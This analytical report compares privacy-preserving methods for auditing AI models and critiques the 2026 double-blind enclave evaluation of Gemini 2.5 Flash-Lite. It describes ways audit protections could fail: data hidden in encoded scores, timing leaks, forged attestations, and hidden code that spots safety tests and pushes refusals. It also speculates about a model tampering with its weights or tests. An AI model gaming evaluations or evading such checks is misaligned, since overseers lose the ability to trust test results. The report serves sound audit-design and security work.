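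That record addresses a gap in the 2024 trial, which did not need to prove which weights the enclave had loaded. A customer can later connect to another enclave and check that its model has the same fingerprint as the audited one. The design is demanding for the developer, which would have to serve its customers from enclaves too.

The prototype ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, an openly available model, on 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. Amazon's enclaves protected ordinary processors but not GPUs, and the researchers had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed model produced 1.84 tokens a second in the enclave, against 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. At those speeds, generating a million tokens would take a little over six days in the enclave and less than an hour and a half on the GPU.

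Most of that delay comes from running the model without a GPU. On the same number of processor cores without an enclave, the model produced 2.04 tokens a second, so the enclave slowed it by only about 10 per cent. Schnabl and colleagues report that their audits cost 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but this matches their figure for the processor without an enclave. Their prices are $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, a ratio of about 48.

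The compressed model also scored 51.4 per cent on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9 per cent for the full model. An enclave can certify that a compressed copy came from a particular original, but an auditor would still be testing a weaker model than the product. The design hides the weights and the questions, but it allows the developer's model code to be part of the enclave's public software, which would reveal the architecture to everyone.

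### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

In the *zkLLMPoT* protocol, the auditor first chooses what to measure, such as the model's accuracy on a labelled test or how often it refuses harmful requests. The developer then commits to the weights. After receiving the test text, the developer runs the model and returns the result with a proof of it.

The largest model that Liang and colleagues timed had 13 billion parameters. Proving its main operations on 512 tokens took 131 seconds on one GPU, and checking the proof took less than half a second. These timings don't cover a whole audit. The auditor has to know the model's architecture, and the developer sees all the test text.

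Proof systems for language models have become much faster. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, needed nearly 15 minutes to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens once. *Sable* (2026) puts the time per parameter per token at 30.2 picoseconds for zkLLM and 0.56 for the newer FlashProve. Some of that improvement comes from a better GPU. FlashProve also handles a far larger model, although only part of it is active for each token.

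FlashProve still takes 71 to 93 times as long to prove a computation as a well-optimised server takes to process the same prompt, according to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026). Song, an independent researcher proposing a rival system, gives this figure second-hand. If the ratio held for a whole audit, one hour of testing on a GPU would need three to four days of proving. Xia and colleagues also list a company's claim to prove a 31-billion-parameter model's output at 53 tokens a second, but the only source is the company's blog.

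Faster methods check less of the computation or expose some of the weights. Song's system checks only a random sample of the computation, and with its default settings a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that produces its proof in milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter model. But each proof contains the weights along a path through the network, which is a problem for a proprietary model whose weights must stay secret.

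Most of these systems also run their proofs on a simplified version of the model. Proofs work on whole numbers, while models normally run on approximate decimals, so the developer converts the weights first. Song points out that the converted model can give different answers from the original in long texts, or when two possible next words are almost equally likely. The proof would then certify a slightly different model from the one customers use.

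### Encrypted computation and purpose-built chips

Secure multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption come closest to what Bucknall and colleagues ask for, because they could hide both the questions and the weights with mathematics alone, but they are also the slowest options. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, describes homomorphic encryption as "impractical by several orders of magnitude" for models of this kind. He adds that multi-party computation has similar overheads and that its communication needs scale badly with model size.

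Bicakci gives no timings, but an older result gives a rough idea of the speed. In 2023, PUMA, a three-party protocol, reportedly took about five minutes to produce one token with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. At that rate, a thousand-token reply would take about three and a half days. The parties in protocols like this have to agree on the sequence of operations, so they all learn the model's architecture.

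*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, open-source processor that could monitor everything going in and out. The enclosure would erase the secrets inside if anyone tried to open it. ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned the report mainly with agreements between states in mind. Private evaluation is one of many other uses, in which the second processor could run an evaluator's test on a developer's model and release only the result.

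This would help against the physical attacks that threaten present enclaves. But the report is a proposal, so there is no model size or slowdown to compare. Petrie and colleagues think some version is feasible, though early ones may have to compromise on security. The same processor could enforce rules, for example by blocking further training if a model fails an evaluation. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that this would give great power to whoever sets the rules, so a developer might reasonably object to using it for audits.

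### Why the pilots used enclaves

| Design | Largest model run | Published speed | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave on ordinary processors | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, compressed (Schnabl and colleagues) | 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 on a GPU | The architecture, if the model's code is public |
| Enclave with a GPU | GPT-2 in 2024, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in 2026 | Less than 5% slower, by a 2023 estimate that Trask and colleagues cite | In the 2024 trial, the architecture and the evaluation code |
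| Zero-knowledge proof of a score | 13 billion parameters (Liang and colleagues) | 131 seconds for 512 tokens, main operations only | The questions and the architecture |
| Secure multi-party computation | Llama, 7 billion parameters, in 2023 | About five minutes a token | The architecture |
| Homomorphic encryption | No comparable audit | Several orders of magnitude too slow (Bicakci) | The model's full answers, to the evaluator |
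| Tamper-proof AI chip | None | None | By design, only the result |

Speed explains why nobody used multi-party computation or homomorphic encryption, but it doesn't fully explain the choice of enclaves over zero-knowledge proofs. An audit happens once per model and can run overnight or for a week, so a large slowdown may be acceptable. At the rate Liang and colleagues measured, proving a million tokens would take about three days on one GPU, which is less time than the Cambridge enclave would need to generate them. The comparison is rough, since the two groups measured different work on different hardware, but it suggests that proofs were not prohibitively slow for a model of that size.

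The pilots with Anthropic and Google set out to hide the questions from the developer and the weights from the evaluator. Zero-knowledge proofs are a poor fit for this because whoever produces the proof has to hold both. A developer producing the proof would see the test, and faster proofs wouldn't change that. An enclave was the only available method that met both goals at a usable speed.

Enclaves also have practical advantages. An enclave with a GPU can run the model without compressing it or converting it to whole numbers. If a test needs a second model as a grader, that model can run in the same enclave, whereas a cryptographic method would have to prove or encrypt the grader's work as well. Cloud companies already rent out the hardware, and Bicakci cites Microsoft's commercial service for private AI inference as a sign that the approach is becoming practical. PySyft already let a data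 owner approve an outsider's code before it ran, so OpenMined could build on it by adding an enclave to run that code.

In exchange, both sides have to trust the hardware's manufacturer. Schnabl and colleagues considered running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each party could choose which manufacturer's signature to trust. That would make scores harder to fake, but it would put the weights and the questions on every machine, and a flaw in any one could leak both.

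### MedPerf, a precedent from medicine

Hospitals had already dealt with a similar problem. Companies that sell software for reading scans want to test it on real patient data, but hospitals can't simply hand over their records. MedPerf, a platform from the AI benchmarking industry consortium MLCommons, lets a hospital test a model on data that never leaves the hospital. According to Trask and colleagues, it combines evaluations from several such institutions.

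MedPerf reverses the usual AI audit by sending the model to whoever holds the test data, whereas OpenMined's workflow sends the evaluator's code to the developer. This protects patients' records, but the developer has to let its model run on a hospital's computers. A developer with a valuable model would object to this for the same reason it would object to giving an evaluator its weights.

More recently, MedPerf evaluated encrypted medical imaging models inside Confidential Space, a Google Cloud service that runs an attested program on material from several parties. This let the developer keep the model secret as well. It is a useful precedent because institutions with confidential data adopted the method for ordinary work. The hospitals, however, were protecting patients, not trying to keep a test out of a model's training data. Two people behind the medical work, Alexandros Karargyris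 of MLCommons and Rene Kolga of Google, also took part in the 2026 evaluation of Gemini, which used the same Google service.

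## The 2026 double-blind evaluation of a Gemini model

On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced that two outside evaluators had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without showing Google their prompts or seeing the model's weights. The model ran in a secure enclave on Google's cloud. OpenMined's PySyft managed the uploads and approvals, as it had in the 2024 trial with Anthropic, but this time both sides had real secrets to protect.

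One evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit launched in January 2026 by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, AVERI's founders wanted to set standards for AI audits. The other evaluator was Singapore's AI Safety Institute, the counterpart of the British institute that took part in 2024.

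Trask and colleagues explained the method in *Double Blind Evals*, released on the day of the announcement. Carly Tryens of AVERI published a separate account. MINT Research summarised both in *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) and added some outside criticism.

### Two sets of prompts and one GPU

| | AVERI's run | The Singapore institute's run |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the prompts | Unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety test that belongs to MLCommons | The institute's own private set |
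| Subjects | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm, violent crime and others | Harmful content in Singapore's context |
| Who graded the replies | AVERI's staff | Not in the technical report |
| Number of prompts | Not in the technical report | Not in the technical report |
| What Google received | A confidential report from AVERI | Not in the technical report |

AILuminate tests whether a chatbot responds safely to dangerous requests. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, it has more than 24,000 prompts per language, half public for practice and half private for the official test. AVERI used prompts from a separate reserve that no model had ever processed, which MLCommons keeps to replace prompts that become less useful for testing.

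The official test's private prompts have already gone to every system MLCommons has graded, so some developers' servers have presumably received them. The reserve prompts had stayed with MLCommons and the suppliers who wrote them under non-disclosure agreements. If they had leaked, MLCommons would have had to commission new ones.

The enclave was a virtual machine, a simulated computer, running in Google Cloud's Confidential Space. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) encrypted its working memory. The model ran on a single NVIDIA H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory and its own protected mode. Google loaded the weights uncompressed, so AVERI tested the full model, whereas Schnabl and colleagues had to test a reduced copy in their 2025 prototype.

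The choice of hardware may have revealed a little about the model's size. If the whole model was in the GPU's memory, its weights take up less than 80 gigabytes, or fewer than 40 billion parameters at the common two bytes each. Google's documentation for the model doesn't state its size.

### One prompt, seven steps

The real prompts are secret, so suppose that one of them asks for help breaking into a former partner's email account. Trask and colleagues' procedure would take it through these steps:

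1. Agree to work together. Google gathers the model's weights and its inference code. AVERI gathers its prompts, including the one about the email account, and the code that will put them to the model.
2. Launch the enclave. One party starts the machine and pays for it. The machine loads its firmware, drivers, operating system and PySyft. The party that launched it can switch it off but has no other special power over it.
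3. Check the software. Google and AVERI each connect from a Python session and ask the enclave for a signed hash of everything it is running.
4. Exchange mock versions. Google can upload a fake model so that AVERI can try out its code, and AVERI can upload fake prompts. They can skip this step if the model has a standard interface.
5. Upload the real material. The email prompt travels to the enclave over an encrypted connection, and so do Google's weights. Each party also uploads its code and may hide some passages from the other.
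6. Review the code. Each party reads what it can of the other's code and approves or rejects it.
7. Run and release. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code. The model reads the email prompt and writes a reply, and the enclave releases the result to whichever party the two chose beforehand.

In the pilot, AVERI held the encryption keys. It encrypted the prompts and decrypted them and the replies, and its own staff judged each reply. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. OpenMined says that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the replies in either evaluator's run.

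The real prompts and weights enter the enclave at step 5, before anybody has approved the code at step 6. PySyft keeps the code from running until then, so both sides depend on PySyft working properly. It is open source, so either side could inspect it, but a bug in it could expose both the prompts and the weights.

AVERI had people grade the replies, which avoided the difficult problem of hiding an automatic grader but, as in the 2024 trial, left it unsolved. MLCommons normally grades AILuminate with a group of specially tuned AI models. To do the same privately, AVERI would have had to put those models and their instructions into the enclave and persuade Google to approve them. Staff could grade outside the enclave, and their grading didn't need Google's approval. AVERI's figures also wouldn't be directly comparable with the grades MLCommons publishes.

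### Hidden code that can only do arithmetic

An enclave protects a customer from the cloud company, but an audit puts two customers in the same enclave, and each also needs protection from the other. Trask and colleagues start from a classic cryptography puzzle in which two millionaires want to find out who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them could launch an enclave with a short open-source program that takes in both balances, outputs who is richer, deletes everything and shuts down. Both would read the program, check the enclave's signed hash and send in their balances.

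The millionaires are safe because they can both read the whole program. An audit is harder because Google's inference code reveals how the model is built, and an evaluator's grading code can reveal how to pass the test. Each side would therefore have to approve a program it hasn't fully read.

Trask and colleagues get around this by observing that a secret program still consists of ordinary operations. A language model's code multiplies tables of numbers, adds them together and picks out the largest values, all of which it can do with functions from public libraries such as PyTorch and JAX. Google wants to hide which operations the code uses and in what order. It can hide that code from AVERI if something guarantees that the code calls only functions on an approved list, and that none of those functions can send data out of the enclave or write it somewhere from which it could leave.

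An OpenMined tool called syft-restrict makes this check when a party submits its code, and the other party receives a signed statement of the outcome along with the visible passages. To send the email prompt to one of Google's servers, a hidden line would have to call a networking function, which isn't on the list, so the check would fail. AVERI would never learn what the hidden lines compute, but it would know that they can't send data to anyone. An evaluator can hide its scoring rules from the developer in the same way.

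This reasoning holds for code that tries to send data out directly, but hidden code could also encode data in the agreed result. A thousand scores between 0 and 1, each given to six decimal places, can hold about 20 bits per score, or about 2,500 bytes in total. A dishonest evaluator whose code could reach the weights could use those digits to copy out pieces of the model, but copying 50 gigabytes this way would take about 20 million runs.

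The same 2,500 bytes could hold a dozen prompts of 200 characters each, so a limit on the size of the result protects a developer much better than it protects an evaluator. The evaluator is safer if the developer receives nothing that its own hidden code has processed. The pilot met this condition because the replies went to AVERI and Google got a report written by people.

Hidden code can also leak information through its running time. Even code that can only do arithmetic can do more of it for some prompts than for others, and a cloud operator may be able to see how long a machine stays busy. Stealing a prompt this way would be very laborious, and nothing suggests that anybody tried. Trask and colleagues don't discuss this risk, though it is relevant to a test in which the developer runs the cloud.

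The larger weakness is that the approved list would not stop hidden code from recognising requests that look like a safety test and pushing the model towards refusing them, since the code could do this using only approved arithmetic. Volkswagen's software did something similar with emissions tests. Trask and colleagues say the method lets each side be confident of both privacy and veracity. They make a good case for privacy, but veracity would require more, such as proof that customers get the same code and weights that were tested.

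### Where the pilot fell short of the design

Google didn't put all of its code under this restriction. That would have required running Flash-Lite using only layers from open-source libraries, which the partners judged too much engineering for the project. Google's proprietary versions of some operations stayed in, and Trask and colleagues acknowledge that "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". They say AVERI knew this and accepted the setup, but they don't say whether the Singapore institute did.

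| | Design | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden code | Calls only approved functions | Some of Google's code was beyond inspection or restriction |
| Operating system | Anyone can rebuild it from public source and get the same hash | Google published the source and the expected hashes, but outsiders couldn't reproduce a build |
| Attestation | Each party verifies the chip maker's signature, with no central service | Google's services signed and verified the report |
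| Result | The evaluator receives summary figures | AVERI received the replies and graded them |

The code that AVERI couldn't fully check was part of the software that ran the model, so it probably handled the prompts in readable form. Google's model server communicated through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine, so it didn't need a network connection to answer AVERI's prompts. If the enclave also prevented the server from opening one, AVERI had good protection even without checking all the code. Trask and colleagues don't describe such a block, and whether there was one would have been the most useful thing to know about the arrangement.

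AVERI could check that the enclave was running a version of the Confidential Space operating system that Google had published, but it had to rely on Google and on whoever validated the build process to believe that this version came from the published source code. Google publishes the source code and the hashes it expects, and outsiders have validated its build process. But each build also uses Google's private signing keys, so anyone who compiles the same source without them gets a slightly different file and therefore a different hash.

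The pilot departed furthest from the design in its attestation. In their general description, Trask and colleagues write that each participant verifies the attestation report for itself, so that nobody has to trust "a central verification service". In the pilot, they relied on Google's services to sign and verify the report. They concede that this "places Google in the verification path" and requires the other participants to trust the company more. The software also included NVIDIA's tools for attesting the GPU, which may have given AVERI a separate check on that chip.

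The pilot also left unclear which model was in the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues had their enclave publish a fingerprint of the tested model, so customers could check whether it matched the model serving them. Trask and colleagues don't mention a fingerprint for Flash-Lite or say whether the enclave included the safety filters that Google applies to its products. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) lists those filters among the model's protections. If the enclave didn't include them, AVERI may have seen harmful replies that customers would never receive. Testing without the filters could be better for some purposes, but readers of the results would need to know.

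### When the developer owns the cloud

Trask and colleagues assume that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer won't collude. That is reasonable for a bank renting a machine from a cloud company that has no use for the bank's data. But in the pilot, the cloud company was also the developer, the party the evaluators most wanted to keep from seeing their prompts.

It helps to ask how somebody at Google could have read the prompt about the email account.

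| Route | What stood in the way |
|---|---|
| Put a leak in the inference code that AVERI couldn't read | Whatever limits the enclave placed on that code's access to the network |
| Publish a doctored version of the operating system | Outside validation of Google's build process, and the risk that another customer would notice |
| Issue a false attestation report | Google's controls over its own services |
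| Attack the chip with physical access to the machine | Intel's and NVIDIA's protections |

None of these routes requires help from Intel or NVIDIA. Only the attack on the chip would involve defeating the hardware, while the others would use software or services that Google controls. The evaluation therefore depends on Google being honest rather than on two companies not colluding. MINT Research similarly notes that Google is still part of the trust chain.

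The evaluators still got more protection than an ordinary promise not to keep logs, which wouldn't stop a prompt from reaching a training set by accident. To steal prompts from the enclave, somebody would have had to deliberately tamper with a system that other customers also use. Google sells Confidential Space to companies that want protection from Google, so it would lose far more from being caught tampering than it could gain from a set of safety prompts. The pilot probably protected the prompts well against accidents and curious employees, but less well against a deliberate decision by the company to take them.

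Google couldn't see the evaluator's test prompts without subverting its own system. Isaac and colleagues put this too strongly in Google's announcement, where they wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The protection may be enough for most tests, but a government institute with classified questions might want more, and Isaac and colleagues say the method will matter most for government bodies and cybersecurity tests.

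Google took less risk than "double-blind" suggests, because its weights never left its infrastructure. It had to trust the enclave to keep AVERI out, but it didn't have to trust another company with the machine running the enclave. The pilot therefore doesn't show that a developer would put its weights on another company's cloud. Anthropic would have had to do that if the 2024 trial on Microsoft's cloud had used a real model.

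A neutral cloud would make the assumption about collusion reasonable again, but Google would have to send its weights to a competitor such as Microsoft or Amazon. It may be easier to leave the machine with Google and keep the company out of the checks. AVERI, or somebody it trusts, could verify the chip's signature against Intel's certificates. Using an operating system that outsiders can rebuild and moving the rest of the inference code onto approved functions would also help. Trask and colleagues plan further work on these gaps. The operator could still physically attack the machine, so a very cautious evaluator might insist on a neutral host.

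The power to switch off the enclave is of limited use. Trask and colleagues don't say which party launched the machine, but even if Google did, it couldn't see the replies and so wouldn't have known whether a run was going badly. An evaluator would therefore gain little by hosting the enclave itself, and would have to pay for it.

### No scores and no timings

No score for Flash-Lite has been published from either run. Trask and colleagues presented the work as a demonstration of a method, and Google received AVERI's findings in confidence. The public therefore knows no more about the model's safety than before, though a pilot doesn't have to serve as a public safety report.

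An outside score would have been useful because Google's own automated tests had produced unfavourable results. According to the model card, Flash-Lite broke Google's text safety policies more often than its predecessor, by 1.2 percentage points in its ordinary mode and 3.7 points when it reasoned before answering. Google said its staff reviewed the flagged replies and found that nearly all of the losses were false positives or not egregious. AVERI was in a good position to check that judgement, since its prompts covered some of the same subjects and Google had never seen them.

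The pilot also didn't test whether hiding the prompts makes a difference. AVERI could have tested the same model on both the unused prompts and AILuminate's public practice prompts. If the model gave unsafe replies to 8 per cent of the unused prompts and only 5 per cent of the public ones, that would suggest the public ones had leaked into its training, provided the two sets were equally hard. About a thousand prompts from each set would usually be enough to detect a gap of that size. AVERI could have published the comparison without revealing any individual prompt.

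The "small-scale" figures in AVERI's report may come from too few prompts for this. If the model gave unsafe replies to 5 of 100 prompts, the true rate could plausibly be between 2 and 11 per cent. The technical report doesn't say how many prompts AVERI used, and it gives their source as AILuminate version 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another.

The paper also contains no timings. It describes the system as "operating with less than 5% compute overhead", a figure that comes from a 2023 post about the H100 on NVIDIA's technical blog, though it reads like a measurement of the pilot. OpenMined relied on the same estimate in 2024. The post came out two years before Flash-Lite, so the figure can't be a measurement of Google's software. The real slowdown may well have been about that small, and even a much larger one would hardly matter for an offline test of one modest model.

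Trask and colleagues think legal agreements and code review are now the main cause of delay, and the pilot could have supplied better evidence for this view. MINT Research dates the pilot to July and August 2026. OpenMined thanks Google's security, legal and engineering staff for engaging with unfamiliar infrastructure, which suggests a good deal of review took place. But nobody has published how many weeks the agreements took or how many people read the code. Another developer considering a private audit would probably want those figures most.

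At the end of the paper's discussion, Trask and colleagues speculate that if a very advanced model tried to alter its weights, its sandbox or the program testing it, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would stop immediately. This doesn't follow from the mechanism they describe. The enclave takes its hashes as each layer of software loads, so a change made afterwards wouldn't alter them. Something would have to keep measuring the software during the run and halt the machine when a measurement changed. That could be built, but the attestation in the pilot didn't guard against tampering by the model.

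### How much "first" covers

Isaac and colleagues call the pilot the "world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier class AI model". Earlier projects met only part of that description. Trask and colleagues rehearsed the same structure in 2024, but without real secrets. Schnabl and colleagues built an enclave that could hide both sides' material, but tested it with an open model and public benchmarks. EleutherAI let outsiders query a private training dataset, but it could read their code.

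MedPerf is the closest precedent. It had already kept developers' imaging models and hospitals' data secret from each other's owners, in the same Google service. The Gemini pilot was apparently the first to provide this mutual secrecy for a commercial language model and a confidential benchmark, which is a real achievement but a narrower one than the headline claim.

The words "frontier class" are the hardest to defend. Google released Flash-Lite in July 2025 as a cheap, fast model for tasks such as translation and classification. Even with its reasoning mode on, it scored 6.9 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. Google DeepMind didn't test it separately for the severe dangers covered by its Frontier Safety Framework, relying instead on its tests of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro because Flash-Lite was less capable. The model was 13 months old by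 the time of the pilot. Google's engineers had good reasons to begin with a small model that fits on one GPU, and the weights of a cheap commercial model are still worth protecting, but the company risked much less than it would have with its best model.

OpenMined goes further and writes that "every AI evaluation up until this point" had required one side to risk exposure. This is wrong for open-weight models, as *Double Blind Evals* makes clear, but close to true for proprietary models tested on secret prompts.

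### How independent the partners were

*Double Blind Evals* has 30 authors, and 15 of them list Google as an affiliation. Eight more work at OpenMined, four at AVERI, two at MLCommons and one at the Singapore institute. Andrew Trask, the first author, is affiliated with both Google, whose model was tested, and OpenMined, which supplied the software meant to keep Google out. Google is also one of OpenMined's early funders.

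The partners knew each other well. William Isaac, who co-wrote Google's announcement, also co-wrote the 2020 paper on structured transparency with Trask. OpenMined thanks Isaac and Brundage, among others, for guiding PySyft. These connections probably explain why the pilot happened, since a company is more likely to put its model into unfamiliar software when its own staff believe in the idea. A developer and an evaluator with no such history might find the process much harder.

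AVERI also had links to the test. Its representatives sat in the MLCommons working groups that wrote AILuminate's list of hazards and the criteria for an unsafe reply. Sean McGregor, one of the four AVERI authors, co-wrote *AILuminate* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, with Ghosh, Frase and colleagues. MLCommons also lists him as a speaker at the benchmark's launch event, when he worked at UL Research Institutes. Trask and colleagues say that MLCommons did not share the prompts broadly with the working groups, so some members may have seen some of them.

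AVERI's involvement in writing the AILuminate criteria matters less than the links between Google and OpenMined. Graders who helped write the criteria may apply them better than strangers would, and AVERI's knowledge of AILuminate does not give Google access to it. AVERI's involvement would matter in judging whether AILuminate is a good test, because AVERI is not neutral on that question.

AVERI appears fairly independent of Google financially. When Varun Godbole asked on X whether DeepMind had paid for the audit, Brundage replied that AVERI "didn't take any compensation for this work". AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, but it accepts API credits from several of them, including Google DeepMind. Credits have some value to an organisation that tests models, but they give a company less leverage over an auditor than a fee it could withhold the next year.

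The security of the arrangement had no comparable outside check. Staff from Google, AVERI and OpenMined examined parts of it, and the paper reports several of its faults, but no published account describes anyone outside the partnership trying to extract a prompt or a weight. Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding for audits, or a rule that "auditees can pay but not select" their auditor. Nobody paid AVERI for the pilot, but Google supplied the model and the cloud and could have declined to take part.

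## Technical and procedural limits on larger audits

The Gemini pilot used a model small enough to run on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The largest commercial models need many times that much memory, and Trask and colleagues say their next step is to link many confidential machines.

### Memory for a trillion-parameter model

A model's weights take up the number of parameters times the bytes that store each one. The GPUs also need working memory for every token of every conversation in progress. The total is

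M = N·b + T·w,

where N is the number of parameters, b the bytes per parameter, T the number of tokens in progress and w the working memory per token. Developers rarely publish these figures for their largest models, so the example is invented. Suppose the model has a trillion parameters and 80 layers, and each layer stores 4,096 two-byte numbers per token. Then w is about 0.66 megabytes, and 32 conversations of 10,000 tokens each need about 210 gigabytes on top of the weights.

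| Bytes per parameter | Weights | Weights and working memory | H100s needed (80 GB each) | B200s needed (183 GB usable each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 GB | 2,210 GB | 28 | 13 |
| 1 | 1,000 GB | 1,210 GB | 16 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 500 GB | 710 GB | 9 | 4 |

The B200 is a newer NVIDIA GPU, and servers usually hold eight of them. The model needs two such servers at two bytes per parameter, but only one server at one byte. Using one byte is sound only if customers also get the one-byte version. Otherwise the evaluator would be testing a compressed copy, as in the Cambridge prototype, where the compressed model did worse on a knowledge test. A model with five trillion parameters at two bytes each would need at least 55 B200s, or seven servers, for its weights alone.

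### How many GPUs an enclave could cover in 2026

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (June 2025) listed confidential computing on the H100 as available for single chips. It also predicted that extending it to several chips might not be too difficult, which proved right within a single server.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested a server with eight B200 GPUs, which encrypt the traffic between them. Each job ran with confidential mode on and off, on the same machine with the same files. Serving a model with 229 billion parameters was 1.5 per cent slower in confidential mode on four GPUs and about 3 per cent slower on eight. The largest model tested had 397 billion parameters.

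Both work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from a low figure. Their result is close to the 2 per cent loss that NVIDIA claims in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, but NVIDIA sells the chips. They also publish much worse figures, with one GPU losing 34 to 39 per cent of its speed when it ran standard software that nobody had adapted to confidential mode.

The slowdown comes from communication with the GPU, which still does arithmetic as fast as before. Each command from the main processor to the GPU travels over an encrypted channel and takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, the software sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay.

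On eight GPUs, the performance loss was 14 per cent for replies of 256 tokens and about 1 per cent for replies of 2,048 tokens. Safety tests produce many short replies, such as refusals, so an audit might incur the larger loss, but 14 per cent hardly matters in a test that runs once.

Using more than one server is harder because confidential mode blocks the direct route GPUs in different machines normally use to exchange data. The data must instead pass through both machines' main processors and their encryption. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the resulting slowdown, but an audit could probably tolerate it. If one server holds the first half of the model's layers and another holds the second, only an intermediate result of perhaps 16 kilobytes per token crosses between them. At 2,500 tokens a second that is 40 megabytes a second, while the encrypted path to a single GPU can carry about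 10 gigabytes a second.

Newer hardware may remove the problem for most models. NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin platform extends confidential computing across a rack of 72 GPUs, and StorageReview describes it as the first rack-scale system to do so. Even if each GPU had only as much memory as a B200, a rack would hold 13 terabytes, enough for the five-trillion-parameter model. Asad and Grunseid also expect a new industry standard to let GPUs and network cards exchange data directly inside the protected boundary. They tested neither the rack nor the standard, so the claims about the rack still rest on NVIDIA's description.

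*The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026) concluded that enclaves were suitable for governing smaller models but not yet frontier ones. That now looks too cautious for any model that fits on one server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) found that using enclaves to verify AI workloads for regulators still needed research and development. That conclusion has held up better because speed is only part of the problem.

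### What encrypted links still reveal

Encryption hides the data GPUs send each other, but an observer may still learn when they send it and how much. *NVBleed* (2025) demonstrated several leaks of this kind over NVIDIA's links between GPUs, including one between separate virtual machines. The paper raises a concern about such links in general, but it doesn't establish how much an observer could learn from a server in confidential mode.

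In its report on the 2024 trial, OpenMined worried that timing would expose the developer's model design. If the developer owns the cloud, as Google did, it already knows the design, and the greater risk is to the evaluator, whose prompts might be exposed. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, so the traffic between GPUs varies somewhat with the prompt. An operator who knew the model well might be able to tell a chemistry question from a request for a poem, though recovering the question itself seems much harder.

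Renting the whole server would keep other customers off the links. The parties could also make every prompt take the same amount of time, though this would reduce speed. According to Asad and Grunseid, NVIDIA already turns off detailed timing and profiling of the GPU in confidential mode to limit such leaks, but this makes it harder for engineers to find out why their software is slow.

### Physical attacks on server enclaves

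In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue published an attack on the newest server enclaves from Intel and AMD. It requires physical access to the machine. Two similar attacks published shortly before, one by the same researchers, worked only on machines with an older type of memory. According to the researchers, quoted in SecurityWeek, the new attack also breaks the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs, which depends on the accompanying Intel or AMD enclave. Both enclave pilots relied on the affected technologies, the 2024 pilot on AMD's and the 2026 pilot on Intel's.

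Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this type are outside their threat models, the lists of attackers that a product is supposed to resist. Intel repeated this position in a security announcement named after the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025). The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD took the same position and planned no fix.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that designers of secure enclaves gave up resistance to physical attack in exchange for very low overhead, so customers have to trust the cloud provider to guard the hardware. This choice is part of the reason enclaves slow computation down so little, which makes them attractive for audits. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security expert Schneier (2025) objected that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against", which is a fair point about what customers expect.

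Trask and colleagues write that a cloud provider couldn't recover readable data even by physically inspecting the machine's memory. The 2025 attacks, which their paper doesn't cite, contradict this.

Some attacks don't need physical access. Tom's Hardware describes 2026 research in which a malicious cloud host could read protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports. Manufacturers can often patch firmware flaws. The attestation report is tied to the firmware's security version, so an evaluator can refuse a machine that lacks the patch. AMD has also fixed a flaw that did require physical access, "as a defense-in-depth" measure, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

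The physical attacks probably matter little for an ordinary safety test on a large commercial cloud. An attacker would have to reach the right machine at the right time, and The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used the October attack outside research.

The risk is much greater when the host is the adversary. If a company sent its weights to a rival's data centre, the rival would have unsupervised access to the machine holding them. With a forged attestation report, the rival could even receive the weights on an unprotected machine without the company noticing. Two governments testing each other's models would have the same problem, with better-equipped opponents. Bicakci warns that state-level attackers may be able to forge attestations when ordinary attackers can't. Purely cryptographic methods wouldn't depend on the hardware in this way, but they are still too slow for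 models of this size.

Physical security is the most practical remedy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests tamper-evident enclosures and cameras around AI chips, and Petrie and colleagues expect early systems to rely on locks, seals and simple sensors while better hardware is developed. Representatives of both sides could also watch the machine during the test. These measures would work with existing servers, but they bring back the travel and site access that remote audits try to avoid.

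### Legal agreements, code review and engineering

According to the reports on both enclave pilots, coordination between people, such as legal agreements and code review, is a bigger obstacle than computing. The only timing data supporting this comes from the 28-minute call in 2024, which included no legal work.

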